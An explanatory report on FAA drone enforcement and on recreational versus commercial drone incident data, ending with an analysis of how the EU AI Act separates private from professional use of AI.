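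The fines were modest. The FAA initially proposed a median of $733 per violation and settled for a median of $476, or roughly $2,900 for a case with six violations. Agency guidance allowed fines of $100 to $1,644 per violation for an individual. Simoneau and colleagues call the FAA's approach "relatively soft-handed". Enforcement was also slow. The median case involving a fine took 337 days from the incident to the final order, and the longest took more than three years.

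### Why a certificate helps the regulator

A fine is usually the only penalty the FAA can impose by itself on someone without a certificate. If the operator has a certificate, the agency can also suspend it for a fixed period or revoke it. In the cases that Simoneau and colleagues studied, the FAA suspended one operator's certificate for 120 days and another's for 90, both for flying over people without authorisation. For someone who earns a living with a drone, four months without work could cost far more than a typical fine.

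Revocation is more serious, because the pilot has to surrender the certificate and usually wait at least a year before applying for a new one. The five cases that involved only a certificate took a median of 167 days, about half as long as those involving fines, but five cases are too few to establish a general difference. In an emergency the FAA can suspend or revoke a certificate at once, before any appeal, which is a clear advantage over a fine that takes a year to settle.

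A certificate also makes it harder for pilots to claim they didn't know the rules, since they passed an examination on them. These advantages depend on people applying for a certificate. The FAA has the least power over an operator who never took the examination, never registered the drone and has no money to pay a fine.

### A company and a video maker

Two well-known cases show the difference. SkyPan International, a Chicago company, took aerial photographs for the property and construction industries. The FAA accused it of making 65 unauthorised flights over Chicago and New York between March 2012 and December 2014, according to *FAA Proposes Record $1.9 Million Civil Penalty Against UAS Operator SkyPan International*, a law firm's summary. Part 107 did not yet exist, and businesses needed individual approval to fly.

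In October 2015 the FAA proposed fining SkyPan $1.9 million, or about $29,000 per flight. In January 2017 SkyPan settled for $200,000, about $3,100 per flight, without admitting or contesting the allegations. AIN's *FAA, SkyPan Settle Charges of Alleged Improper Drone Flights* (2017) calls the settlement the largest penalty the FAA had collected for drone flights. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, SkyPan also agreed to pay another $150,000 if it broke aviation rules in the following year, to pay $150,000 more if it broke the terms of the settlement, and to help the FAA produce three public service announcements about drone rules.

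Michael DiCiurcio filmed Philadelphia from the air for his YouTube channel, PhillyDroneLife. The government alleged that from December 2019 he flew at night close to tall buildings, over people and cars, and in controlled airspace near the airport. On one flight he almost hit a church steeple, and on another he lost control of the drone. DroneXL (2020), a drone news site, reported that the FAA accused him of breaking 12 rules over 26 flights. The agency proposed a fine of $182,004, or about $7,000 per flight.

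It is debatable whether DiCiurcio was a hobbyist. He had no remote pilot certificate, and the drone lawyer Jonathan Rupprecht, one of Simoneau's co-authors, said his flights fell outside the recreational exception. According to the Washington Times (2024), the FAA made a different argument, that he was trying to make money from his videos and so had to meet the standards for commercial pilots. Either argument puts him under Part 107. The FAA did not have to prove that he was running a business to charge him.

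The agency first sent one drone operator written warnings and tried to counsel him. According to The Washington Times, he hung up when officials telephoned to offer training and safety tips. He told a local television station that he was on welfare and lived in his mother's home, and said of the fine, "I have nothing." In February 2024 the government sued him, seeking penalties and an order to stop flying. The court granted a preliminary injunction that month and later sanctioned him for contempt. He surrendered drones and other equipment in May.

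The case ended in January 2025 with a consent judgment, a settlement that a court can enforce. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, in *Consent Judgment Entered Against Philadelphia Drone Flyer For Violations of FAA Regulations*, DiCiurcio admitted the violations and agreed never to fly a small drone in the United States again or apply for a certificate. He also had to take down his channel and forfeit the equipment he had surrendered.

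Accounts of the fine differ. DroneDJ's *FAA grounds YouTuber* (2025) reported that the judgment let the pilot avoid it, while Delaware Valley News' *Philadelphia Area Reckless Drone Pilot Gets In Serious Trouble By The FAA* (2025) reported that he could owe $182,000 if he flew again. Both may be right, if the government agreed not to collect the money as long as he doesn't fly. The prosecutors' announcement does not mention a fine.

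SkyPan had revenue and corporate clients, so the threat of another $300,000 in penalties gave it a strong reason to comply. A large fine would have little effect on a man who said he had no money, and he had no certificate to suspend. Federal prosecutors had to go to a judge to ban him permanently, about five years after the first alleged flights. The government does not have the resources to do that often. The Washington Times described court action as rare and reported that the FAA filed only 13 civil penalty cases against drone users in fiscal year 2023.

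### The stricter policy of 2026

The emphasis on education weakened after President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring American Airspace Sovereignty*, on 6 June 2025. The order called for full enforcement of the law against drone operators who endanger the public, violate airspace restrictions or use a drone to further another crime. On 21 January 2026 the FAA issued a bulletin that makes legal enforcement mandatory in all three cases.

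Inspectors must now send such cases to the agency's lawyers. They may not use compliance or administrative actions instead, except where the bulletin allows it, according to Autonomy Global's *Hammer and Nails*. The 2026 bulletin also covers drone operators without a remote pilot certificate, including hobbyists who break the rules, whereas the previous bulletin applied only to certificate holders, according to the National Agricultural Aviation Association's *FAA Implements Special Emphasis Enforcement Program for UAS Operations* (2026).

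Mandatory legal action creates a lot of work for a small staff, and in April 2026 the FAA introduced a quicker procedure called the Drone Expedited and Targeted Enforcement Response, or DETER. It is open to individuals accused of a first violation (Federal Register, 2026). The FAA sends the operator a notice offering a much smaller fine or much shorter suspension than usual. The operator has ten days to sign the notice, pay the fine or surrender the certificate, and complete any corrective action, such as training.

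Anyone who accepts the offer admits the violation and gives up the right to appeal. The violation stays on the person's record, and nobody can use the programme twice. An operator who refuses goes through the ordinary process, where the FAA may add charges. DETER works somewhat like a traffic ticket. It could solve the problem of delay, but the FAA still needs a name and address to send the notice to.

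The programme excludes offences involving alcohol, drugs, weapons or unrelated crimes, as well as especially serious misconduct. It applies only at places and times the FAA selects. AAAE's *FAA Establishes New Policy Aimed at Increasing Enforcement Actions* (2026), an alert for airport managers, says the agency needed a more streamlined process because many drones are flying and its staff is limited.

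### Who has been fined recently?

Congress raised the maximum fine to $75,000 per violation in 2024, but actual fines are much lower. In February 2026, the FAA (2026) reported 18 fines of between $1,771 and $36,770 for violations from 2023 to 2025. The largest was for a flight near emergency aircraft during a wildfire. The agency also suspended or revoked the certificates of eight remote pilots in 2025. One had flown over people at an American football game in Baltimore, and another had made several safety errors while running a drone light show in Orlando.

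The FAA presented these figures as an increase in enforcement. Certificate actions did rise, from three in three years to eight in one, but the 18 fines are close to the yearly average of 17 in GAO's data for 2015 to 2018. The report covers cases from before the 2026 bulletin, so it cannot show whether the new policy has had any effect.

According to an article in DroneXL, none of the fined operators held a Part 107 certificate or had registered their drones as required. The article describes only four of the 18 cases, and the FAA did not say in its announcement who held a certificate. The claim is plausible, but the published evidence does not establish it for the other 14.

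An earlier announcement also supports this. In August 2024, the FAA (2024) said it had proposed fines totalling $341,413 against 27 people, an average of about $12,600 each. It described six of the cases, and none of those six people had a remote pilot certificate. The FAA chose which cases to describe, so they may not be typical.

Simoneau and colleagues explain that the FAA generally fines businesses and people without certificates, while it can suspend or revoke the certificates of those who have them. A list of fines will therefore contain mostly uncertified people, whoever breaks the rules more often, and even a list with no certified pilots on it would not show that they behave better. In 2025, for example, the agency fined an uncertified operator $20,371 for a January flight near Mar-a-Lago, President Trump's Florida home, and revoked a certified pilot's certificate for a September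 flight near the same property.

The lack of a certificate doesn't show that somebody was flying for fun, because an unlicensed property photographer and a hobbyist filming a football stadium would both appear as uncertified operators. To compare commercial and recreational operators, the FAA would have to record the purpose of each flight.

### The World Cup

The football World Cup, which the United States co-hosted in June and July 2026, tested enforcement on a larger scale. The FAA banned unauthorised drones within three nautical miles of stadiums on match days. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, breaking the ban could bring criminal penalties of up to a year in prison and a $100,000 fine, and civil penalties of up to $75,000 per violation. The authorities could also seize the drone.

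By 4 July the FBI and its partners had seized more than 600 drones across the 11 American host cities, according to an FBI statement quoted by TechRadar. They used radar, radio-signal detectors and teams stationed around the stadiums. The FBI's Miami office seized 54 drones in Florida and ticketed 49 operators, TRT World reported. Investigators could find many of the operators because they already knew where and when to look. Using the same method in ordinary parks and back gardens would be far too expensive.

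AVweb's *More Than 300 Drones Seized Near World Cup Venues* attributes many of the violations to recreational pilots who did not know the rules. Scripps News' *Drone crackdown* (2026) describes a 26-year-old Texan who faced charges for flying too close to a World Cup event while trying to film a church in Houston. A seizure does not prove a violation, and the published counts do not separate recreational from commercial flights.

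The FAA had said it would use DETER at the tournament, but it does not appear to have published how many cases it settled this way. Its descriptions of the programme also leave some doubt about which World Cup cases could qualify. The only airspace restrictions the policy expressly excludes are those that protect the president and other public figures, but the press release launching DETER (FAA, 2026) excludes unauthorised flights in restricted airspace. If inspectors followed the press release, most operators who flew drones over the stadiums would have been ineligible.

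### How far can police use Remote ID?

Remote ID, the signal that gives a drone's identity and location, should make it easier to find operators in places without special teams. But when auditors contacted state, local and tribal police agencies for GAO's *Drones* (2024), the agencies knew little about Remote ID or how it could help an investigation. The FAA had few resources to teach them. It was building a system to let police look up a drone's registration details from its signal, but had no timetable for releasing it.

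By January 2026 the FAA had built the system, which lets authorised users look up a drone's registration and flight permissions. The Department of Homeland Security has an agreement to use it, but the Justice Department chose not to take part and has no direct access. In March 2026 FAA staff showed state and local police an application that displays registration data for drones flying nearby. GAO then considered its recommendation on police support fulfilled, but its recommendation that Homeland Security plan the release of the department's own police application remained open.

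With the application, an officer who picks up a drone's signal may be able to get a name within minutes, where an inspector in 2019 had to wait for a special agent to search the register. But this works only if the drone is both broadcasting and registered. According to DroneXL, the drone that flew over a crowd at a Florida music festival in 2024 was neither. None of the four fined operators the site describes had registered, so even a working signal would not have matched a name in the FAA's records. An officer could still use a signal's location data to find the pilot, but only while the drone was in the air.

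## Do recreational or commercial drones cause more incidents?

Neither group has a reliable incident rate. Calculating one requires knowing who caused each incident, why that person was flying and how much the group flies. Witnesses rarely know who was flying, pilots choose whether to report to NASA, and the FAA estimates flights by surveying only people who have registered.

### Sightings and near misses

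Pilots, members of the public and police officers report drone sightings to the FAA. The agency receives more than 100 reports a month from around airports, according to a NASA bulletin reposted by Napier-Sewell (2025). An Associated Press (AP) analysis, carried in The Independent's *US airports face an increasing collision risk as drone use spikes*, found at least 160 in one month in early 2025. Some of these flights may have been lawful, since a witness cannot see whether a drone has permission. Witnesses also usually cannot tell whether the operator is working or flying for fun.

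Some reported drone sightings don't involve a drone. After a wave of reports over New Jersey, *Nothing Mysterious About This Drone Report*, an opinion column in the aviation magazine Business Jet Traveler, argued that many of the "drones" in photographs on social media were airliners, business jets or helicopters with their lights on.

Professional pilots can be unsure whether they saw a drone, too. NASA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Reports* (2026) contains 50 recent submissions to the agency's voluntary safety reporting system, 18 of them from the crews of ordinary aircraft. In six of those 18, the crew was not certain the object was a drone. One pilot thought it might have been a kite, another thought it might have been a bird, and a third reported only an "unknown object".

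The AP used the same NASA system to count near midair collisions involving passenger planes at the 30 busiest US airports. Over a decade, drones accounted for 122 of 240 reports, or 51%. In 2024 their share was nearly two-thirds, the highest since 2020. This share can rise because drones come close more often or because other aircraft do so less often.

In August 2024, a drone came within 50 feet of the wing of a jet leaving Newark. In October, pilots near Miami reported a close encounter at 4,000 feet, ten times the usual limit for both hobbyists and Part 107 pilots. If the object was a drone, its operator probably broke the rules, but its altitude and distance from the aircraft don't show whether the flight was recreational or commercial.

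Reports from lower altitudes have the same problem. AVweb's *Ag Aircraft Drone Encounters Increased In 2025 Season* reports that 20% of agricultural aircraft operators had unsafe encounters with drones in 2025, but a farm surveyor's drone looks much like a hobbyist's from the cockpit.

Investigators have similar difficulties after an incident. For *Organizational and Socio-Technical Challenges in UAV Incidents*, Grispos, Doctor and colleagues (2026) held a focus group with people from US industry and government who work on drones or on defences against them. The main obstacles the group identified included fragmented reporting and the difficulty of linking a flight to a person.

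### Who reports, and who gets fined?

Drone operators can also report their own mistakes to NASA. NASA's *UAS Safety Reporting* describes the system as confidential, voluntary and non-punitive, and invites reports from both recreational flyers and Part 107 crews. These reports usually indicate which kind of operator was involved, so they seem like a natural way to compare the two groups.

The Business Jet Traveler column analysed an earlier set of 50 reports, half of which concerned broken rules. Of these, certified Part 107 pilots filed about 16 (64%), recreational flyers about five (20%) and air traffic controllers about four (16%). Taken at face value, these figures suggest that professionals break the rules three times as often as hobbyists.

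A more likely explanation is that professionals have more reason to report. The FAA offers people who report safety information protection against fines and against action on their certificates. Certified pilots have a certificate to protect, and they are more likely to have heard of the reporting system. Hobbyists who stray into controlled airspace may not realise they have done anything wrong, and those who do may not know they can report it to NASA.

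Fines have the opposite bias from the NASA reports. They fall largely on people without certificates, partly because the FAA can suspend a certified pilot instead. Someone could therefore blame professionals by looking only at the NASA reports, or people without certificates by looking only at fines. Combining the two sources would not cancel out the biases, because nobody knows how large either one is.

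The balance between Part 107 and recreational reports also varies between sets. In the January 2026 set, Part 107 pilots filed 15 reports, recreational flyers nine and government operators six. Twelve of the Part 107 reports and all nine recreational ones described an actual or possible rule breach, a ratio of four to three, compared with about three to one in the earlier set. Neither set is a random sample, so the change is not evidence that professionals have improved. NASA warns against using its reports to infer how common a problem is, and treats the number of reports only as a minimum for the number of events.

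Recreational and Part 107 pilots reported similar mistakes. All nine recreational reports and 11 of the 15 Part 107 reports involved restricted airspace or excessive altitude. One hobbyist assumed that unlocking the manufacturer's geofence, software that keeps a drone out of certain areas, was the same as getting permission to fly there. A Part 107 pilot flew too high because the controller displayed altitude in the wrong units.

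NASA's categories are also blurred. One of the "recreational" reports came from a qualified flight instructor with a remote pilot certificate, who was flying for fun under Part 107. His usual airspace app had closed, and the aviation chart he checked instead did not mark the restricted area he flew over. One of the "Part 107" reports also came from a certified pilot and concerned several recreational flights.

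### A closer look at Part 107 incidents

In *An Examination of UAS Incidents*, Sun and Hubbard (2025) studied NASA reports about flights by Part 107 pilots. Of the 150 incidents they broke down by type of airspace, about 95 were airspace violations and only six were near misses with crewed aircraft.

In controlled airspace, most of the reports concerned missing permission or flights above an authorised altitude. In uncontrolled airspace, 20 of the 38 reports involved equipment trouble such as a failed battery or a lost GPS signal, and ten drones crashed or flew away. Certifying that pilots have learned the rules does not prevent battery failures.

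Sun and Hubbard also compared the characteristics of Part 107 and recreational operations. Such a comparison can show whether the two groups report different problems, but not which group has more incidents per flight, because it does not include the number of flights and the groups have different reasons to report.

Several of the cases show the pressures of paid work. One operator on a photo shoot knew he needed authorisation but flew without it to avoid a long return trip. In two night searches, public safety operators knowingly broke airspace rules because they considered the mission urgent. In another case, a drone crashed in an area where crewed aircraft often fly low, and the organisation threatened to fire any of its pilots who disclosed the accident. An employer may therefore discourage a pilot from reporting an incident, even though holding a certificate gives the pilot a reason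 to report it.

### Listening for drones

Radio receivers avoid some of these problems because they do not depend on anyone's willingness to report. ASSURE, a university research alliance that works for the FAA, collected Remote ID signals at seven sites in Indiana and Florida from November 2023 to November 2024 for its *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025). It chose sites near airports and other aviation activity, so the results do not represent the whole country.

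The researchers had altitude data for 6,037 flights. About 22% went above the usual 400-foot limit, with 573 peaking between 400 and 500 feet and 781 reaching 500 feet or more. Most did not stay there for long. Drones spent roughly 14% of their recorded flying time above 400 feet, including about 10% above 500 feet, where crewed aircraft routinely fly.

Not all of these flights were illegal. According to General Aviation News' *New research warns of drone risks to aircraft* (2025), some operators may have had FAA approval, but the researchers could not tell which. A Part 107 pilot is also allowed to fly higher near a tall structure. In a sample of 88 flights near towers and buildings in Fishers, Indiana, none went more than 400 feet above the top of the structure.

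The ASSURE researchers used drone models to infer who was flying high. Three consumer drones, the DJI Mavic 2 Pro, Mini 3 Pro and Mavic 3, appeared disproportionately often at 500 feet and above. Two pricier DJI models with specialised sensors, whose buyers are mostly businesses, appeared there less often than expected. The researchers concluded that the high flights were "more likely to represent recreational than commercial operations", but acknowledged that Remote ID data cannot confirm a flight's purpose.

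This is the best available evidence that hobbyists fly too high more often than commercial pilots, but it is indirect. The researchers believed that most of the flights they detected were recreational, partly because activity rose on holiday weekends. If so, most of the high flights would be recreational even if both groups flew high equally often. The over-representation of certain models is more informative than the total, but it doesn't show who was flying them, since many property photographers use the same consumer drones as hobbyists.

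The receivers also miss a lot of flights, probably more recreational than commercial ones. In April 2025, about 50% of Part 107 registrations had Remote ID equipment listed, compared with 31% of recreational ones. These figures aren't quite comparable because a business registers each drone separately, while a hobbyist uses one registration for all of them. Flyers who haven't fitted the equipment may also be less careful about other rules, so the receivers may miss some of the worst offenders.

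A follow-up project uses 166 sensors at 64 locations. In its 2025 results, reported in Unmanned Airspace's *DJI drones account for more than 96% of US operations*, 5.3% of drone operations were above 500 feet. That share is lower than in the first study, but the two studies covered different places, so the difference does not show that behaviour improved.

The result for areas around airports looks more worrying. The FAA publishes maps of the maximum heights at which it can quickly approve flights in these areas, and 58% of flights in the mapped areas went above those heights, according to DroneXL (2026). Some of these pilots may have had separate approval to fly higher. ASSURE's *Analyze Drone Traffic*, the project's own summary, calls the findings preliminary and mentions problems with data quality.

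The follow-up project also counted requests for permission to fly in controlled airspace. From January to November 2025, Part 107 pilots made about 502,000 requests (73%) and recreational flyers about 187,000 (27%). The recreational share is surprisingly small, since hobbyists make more than half of all flights by the FAA's estimates. They may fly mostly in places away from airports, or they may often fly near airports without asking permission. These explanations have opposite implications for safety, and the receiver data cannot show which is correct.

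### How much does each group fly?

The main source on how much each group flies is an annual FAA survey. For its *Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Survey Report 2024*, the agency emailed nearly 98,000 registered flyers, and 24% responded. The agency estimated that recreational flyers made 21.7 million flights in 2024 and Part 107 operators made 16.7 million, which would make 57% of flights recreational.

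The survey covers only registered operators, some of whom are hard to classify as recreational or commercial. Of the Part 107 respondents, 56% had made at least one flight for work or another non-recreational purpose, including police work and university research, 36% had flown only for fun, and 8% had not flown. The FAA left the 36% who flew only for fun out of its national total. They averaged 26 flights each, compared with 131 for those who had made non-recreational flights. If the respondents are typical, the total omits about two million leisure flights. Including them would raise the recreational share only from 57% to 59%.

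A bigger uncertainty is how the FAA counted flights by people who fly for both work and fun. The average working operator made 131 flights, of which 95 were for work. The FAA does not make clear whether its total of 16.7 million excludes the rest. If it includes them in the same proportion, about 4.6 million of those flights were recreational, and the recreational share would be 69%.

The comparison also depends on whether exposure is measured in flights or hours. In the 2025 survey, recreational flights lasted about 17 minutes on average and work flights 24 minutes. Applied to the 2024 totals, these averages give about 6.2 million recreational hours and 6.7 million commercial hours, so professionals may have spent slightly more time in the air even though hobbyists made more flights.

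Location also matters, because many recreational flights take place at club fields, which often have their own safety rules and few passers-by. In the 2025 survey, hobbyists with one or two registered aircraft reported an average of 45 flights, including 21 at designated flying sites. Hobbyists with more than two aircraft reported an average of 75, including 40 at such sites. Weighted by the number of registered flyers in each group, these averages imply that nearly half of recreational flights take place at designated sites.

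Traditional model aircraft enthusiasts account for much of this. People who identified only as model aircraft operators made 143 flights a year on average, compared with 26 for people who identified only as drone operators. An incident rate for all hobbyists would therefore mix two different activities, and the many uneventful flights at clubs could hide a higher rate elsewhere.

The FAA published the 2025 averages in a 2026 compendium to its aviation forecast. The compendium also shows that the groups are changing:

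- Recreational registrants fell from about 392,000 in 2024 to 323,000 in 2025.
- The Part 107 registry grew by about 24,000 drones, to nearly 425,000.
- The share of Part 107 respondents who flew only for fun fell from 36% to 26.7%.

The last change may partly reflect a new sampling method, which gave more weight to people with several registered aircraft. The FAA has not yet published a national flight total for 2025. Multiplying its averages by the number of registrants gives a crude estimate of about 15 million recreational flights, well below the 21.7 million for 2024, but a change in method could explain some of the difference.

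The survey cannot reach people who fly only drones under 0.55 pounds, and only for fun, because they do not have to register. The FAA estimates from import records that the country had about 885,000 such drones in 2025, down from 1.4 million in 2023. Most are probably toys and starter models, but the DJI Mini 4 Pro, which ASSURE's receivers detected more often than any other model, also weighs just under the limit.

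### What if unregistered flyers were included?

Some people who should register do not. DroneXL considers the FAA's count of recreational flyers almost certainly too low, because many hobbyists don't know about the rule or don't bother with it. To see how much this could matter, suppose that 50% of recreational flyers and 80% of commercial ones register, two percentages invented for the purpose. Suppose also that unregistered flyers make as many flights as registered ones. Each total then has to be divided by the share of flyers who register:

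recreational flights = 21.7 million ÷ 0.50 ≈ 43 million

commercial flights = 16.7 million ÷ 0.80 ≈ 21 million

The recreational share rises from 57% to just over two-thirds. But people who do not bother to register may also fly less, and if they fly half as often, the share is about 63%. The calculation leaves out hobbyists who fly only the lightest drones.

### Collisions on both sides

Altitude violations are common, but collisions with aircraft are rare. The best-known collisions involve people flying for their own purposes. In September 2017, a DJI drone struck a US Army Black Hawk helicopter near Staten Island, New York, damaging a rotor blade, but the helicopter landed safely. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates aviation accidents, found that the recreational operator had deliberately flown the drone out of his sight and did not fully know the rules. He did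 not know about the collision until investigators contacted him, so he could not have reported it voluntarily before then.

In January 2025, a drone hit a firefighting plane during the Los Angeles wildfires. According to the AP, it punched a hole in the left wing, and officials grounded the plane for several days. The operator had launched the drone to look at fire damage, although the FAA had restricted drone flights in the area. He lost sight of it after it flew about a mile and a half. He pleaded guilty to a federal charge of reckless flying.

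Both operators broke the line-of-sight rule, so their flights were already illegal, and stricter rules for hobbyists would not have changed that. More knowledge might have helped the first man, and better enforcement might have deterred the second.

The most serious recent injury to a spectator came from a professional light show over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. Drones fell during the show in December 2024, and one struck a seven-year-old boy, who needed heart surgery. The company had FAA permission to fly many drones at once. A hobbyist is unlikely to cause this kind of accident, because few hobbyists own hundreds of drones or fly them in front of a crowd. Commercial flying can create risks that recreational flying seldom does, even when the operators are certified and approved.

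The show also illustrates how hard it is to choose a unit of exposure. The FAA's survey defines a flight as one take-off and landing, so a show with several hundred drones could count as several hundred flights, even though one set-up mistake can affect all of them.

Less serious collisions have happened under Part 107 too, and even perfect compliance would not prevent every collision. Sun and Hubbard describe a drone that was filming guests beside a hot air balloon when another balloon drifted close. The drone went out of control and hit the second balloon's basket. In a report cited by Business Jet Traveler, a helicopter pilot flying low along a shore hit what he believed was a drone at about 300 feet. He thought both aircraft had been there legally, and planned to fly higher in future.

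The Eno Center for Transportation's *Guiding the New UAS Industry to Safety Excellence* (2023) argues that commercial operators pose a higher risk than hobbyists at recognised flying sites, who have flown safely for decades. That is plausible, but club members are the most organised hobbyists, so the comparison is weak evidence about someone who buys a drone and flies it from a balcony.

### Can the two groups be ranked?

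Even with a perfect count of incidents, the answer would depend on how exposure is measured. Suppose, for illustration, that recreational flyers caused 50 incidents in total in 2024 and commercial flyers also caused 50. The table uses the estimates above to compare their rates under four measures. A figure below 1 means recreational flyers had the lower rate.

| Measure of exposure | Recreational | Commercial | Recreational rate ÷ commercial rate |
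| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flights by registered operators | 21.7 million | 16.7 million | 0.8 |
| Flights, including unregistered operators (invented registration rates) | 43 million | 21 million | 0.5 |
| Hours flown by registered operators | 6.2 million | 6.7 million | 1.1 |
| Flights by registered operators, excluding designated flying sites | 11.4 million | 16.7 million | 1.5 |

The last row assumes that all 50 recreational incidents happened away from designated sites. With the same number of incidents in both groups, hobbyists could look half or one and a half times as dangerous as professionals, depending on the measure. Only a large difference in the number of incidents would produce the same ranking under all four measures. For example, if hobbyists caused three times as many incidents as professionals, they would have the higher rate in every row.

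No existing source can show whether the difference is that large. Part 107 pilots must report serious accidents to the FAA and hobbyists generally need not, so even the official accident reports would undercount recreational accidents. Severity is even harder to compare, because there are only a handful of collisions, too few to estimate a reliable rate.

Hobbyists probably fly too high more often than commercial operators, which gives the FAA a reason to teach them the rules. Some hobbyists are also harder to identify, because people who fly only the lightest drones recreationally do not have to register. Neither point proves that hobbyists cause more harm, since the danger also depends on who is nearby. An unregistered drone over an empty field endangers almost nobody, while the drones in Orlando were flying beside a crowd with the FAA's permission.

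## Where do AI laws draw the line between commercial and private use?

A hobbyist drone pilot who fails to meet a condition of the recreational exception must follow Part 107, but AI laws have no equivalent set of default rules. Someone who is not a deployer has no duties as a user of AI, so the definition of "deployer" is important. The EU and Colorado limit the term to professional or business use, while Texas does not.

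### The EU's two exclusions

The AI Act excludes private use in two places. Article 3(4) defines a deployer as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except in the course of "a personal non-professional activity". Article 2(10) exempts individuals from deployer obligations when they use AI in "a purely personal non-professional activity". The wording is the same in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, an online copy of the Act as amended in July 2026.

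The second exclusion seems redundant, since a person who is not a deployer has no deployer's obligations to be exempted from. But it adds the word "purely", which could matter if a court has to interpret it.

Being a deployer does not by itself bring many duties. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions about the Act, most AI systems carry no additional legal obligations. A freelance translator who uses a chatbot to tidy up her invoices is a deployer but has almost nothing to do. Most of the duties come with "high-risk" systems, such as those that sift job applications or assess whether someone is creditworthy. A deployer of one of these has to:

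- follow the provider's instructions;
- monitor the system and act on risks and serious incidents;
- assign a suitably equipped person to oversee it;
- tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them.

Suppose a bank uses a credit-scoring tool to decide on a loan, and a man uses the same tool to decide whether to lend money to his brother-in-law. Once the high-risk rules apply, the bank must have someone oversee the tool and must tell the applicant about it, but the man doesn't have to do either.

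Article 50 of the Act separately requires deployers who make deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. A newspaper that publishes a fake video of a minister must label it, but a private individual who posts the same video for fun does not have to, even if more people see his copy. In both cases, the provider of the video generator must make its output detectable as artificial.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

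In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It left the definition of a deployer and the private-use exclusion alone, but postponed most of the duties that depend on them. The main dates are now:

- 2 February 2025: the original bans, for example on social scoring.
- 2 August 2026: the duty to disclose deepfakes, which the EU did not postpone, as AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian communications regulator, confirms.
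- 2 December 2026: new bans on AI systems that make intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.
- 2 December 2027: the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring.
- 2 August 2028: the rules for high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws.

The bank and the brother-in-law are therefore in almost the same position under the Act until December 2027, and possibly for longer. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, systems that reach the market before then come under the high-risk rules only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

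### Earning money and breaking the law

The Act does not define a personal non-professional activity. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, offer a non-binding interpretation, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. Under the guidelines, an activity is professional if it brings a person "an economic benefit on a regular basis" or is otherwise part of a business, trade, occupation or freelance work. An unpaid activity qualifies as personal and non-professional only if the person is also acting in a personal capacity.

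The Commission also considers criminal activity never purely personal, even when nobody profits from it. Someone who commits a lesser breach, for example of consumer or data protection law, keeps the exclusion, but those laws still apply.

The European Union's amended text bans using AI to make intimate deepfakes only where "the deployer uses the system for the purpose". Van de Sloot gives the example of a man who makes a sexual deepfake of his former girlfriend on his own computer. Under the Commission's reading, he is a deployer and the ban applies if making the video is already a crime in his country. Otherwise, he is probably a private user and the ban does not cover him. So for private individuals, the ban mostly adds a second penalty to conduct that prosecutors can already charge. The Commission's guidelines predate the ban, however, and it may yet interpret the ban more broadly.

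Under the same reading, a man who clones a voice to trick a pensioner out of her savings is a deployer and must disclose that the voice is fake. He will not do so, but the authorities can then also fine him for failing to disclose it.

### The camera that filmed the street

The closest case law concerns the household exemption in EU data protection law, which covers an individual's "purely personal or household activity". František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, fixed a camera to his house after unknown people repeatedly broke his windows. It recorded his entrance, the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. In October 2007 someone shot at a window with a catapult, and the recording helped the police identify two suspects. One of them challenged the filming, and the Czech data protection authority found that Ryneš had broken the law by recording people in the street without telling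 them or getting their consent.

In *Ryneš* (2014), the Court of Justice held that the household exemption did not cover Ryneš's filming. His camera pointed outwards and partly covered a public space, so the filming was not "purely" personal. National courts could still weigh his interest in protecting his family and property when they applied the rest of the law, and the Court did not order him to take the camera down.

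Ryneš did not use the camera commercially, but he lost the exemption because of whom he filmed. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the Court had already refused the exemption to a Swedish church volunteer who put details about fellow parish workers on a website. Her work was unpaid and charitable, but anyone on the internet could read the page.

The European Commission's guidelines on AI place less weight on bystanders. In one example, a person who uses facial recognition at home to control access and watch the entrance has none of a deployer's duties, even if he has to pass some of the footage to the police. The example does not mention the pavement outside. If the Court interpreted the AI Act as it did the household exemption, a camera that recognised passers-by might fall outside the exemption in Article 2(10). The owner could reply that he was never a deployer, because the definition of a deployer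 lacks the word "purely". Until the Court decides, such a camera is subject to data protection law but probably not to the AI Act's duties for deployers.

The *Ryneš* test fits the case for regulating private use better than an income test does, because it takes bystanders into account. But it is more expensive to enforce, because it regulates everyone whose doorbell camera films part of a road.

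### Research, free releases and modified models

Some exclusions apply to professionals and amateurs alike. Article 2(6) excludes AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a legal analysis from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that the two are complementary because the first depends on the system's purpose and the second on its stage of development. A hobbyist who retrains an image model at home benefits from Article 2(8) until he releases the result. Article 2(8) does not cover tests in real-world conditions, such as the Commission's example of a town that tries out facial recognition on volunteers in the street during carnival.

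A person who builds a system and runs it at home is harder to classify. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use" and, unlike placing it on the market, does not require a commercial activity. Pistillo relies on this wording to argue that the Act can apply to AI companies that keep a system for internal use. The same literal reading might make a home tinkerer a provider, and Article 2(10) exempts only deployers. The argument is weaker for the tinkerer, because a provider must act under "its own name or trademark", and few people put either on a program that nobody else will see. Even if the tinkerer counts as a provider, the Act imposes few duties on providers of low-risk systems.

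Article 2(12) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, which let others use, change and redistribute them. The exemption does not cover systems that are high-risk, fall under one of the Act's bans or come under the transparency rules of Article 50. The Act therefore exempts an open-source program that sorts holiday photographs but still applies to one that ranks job applicants.

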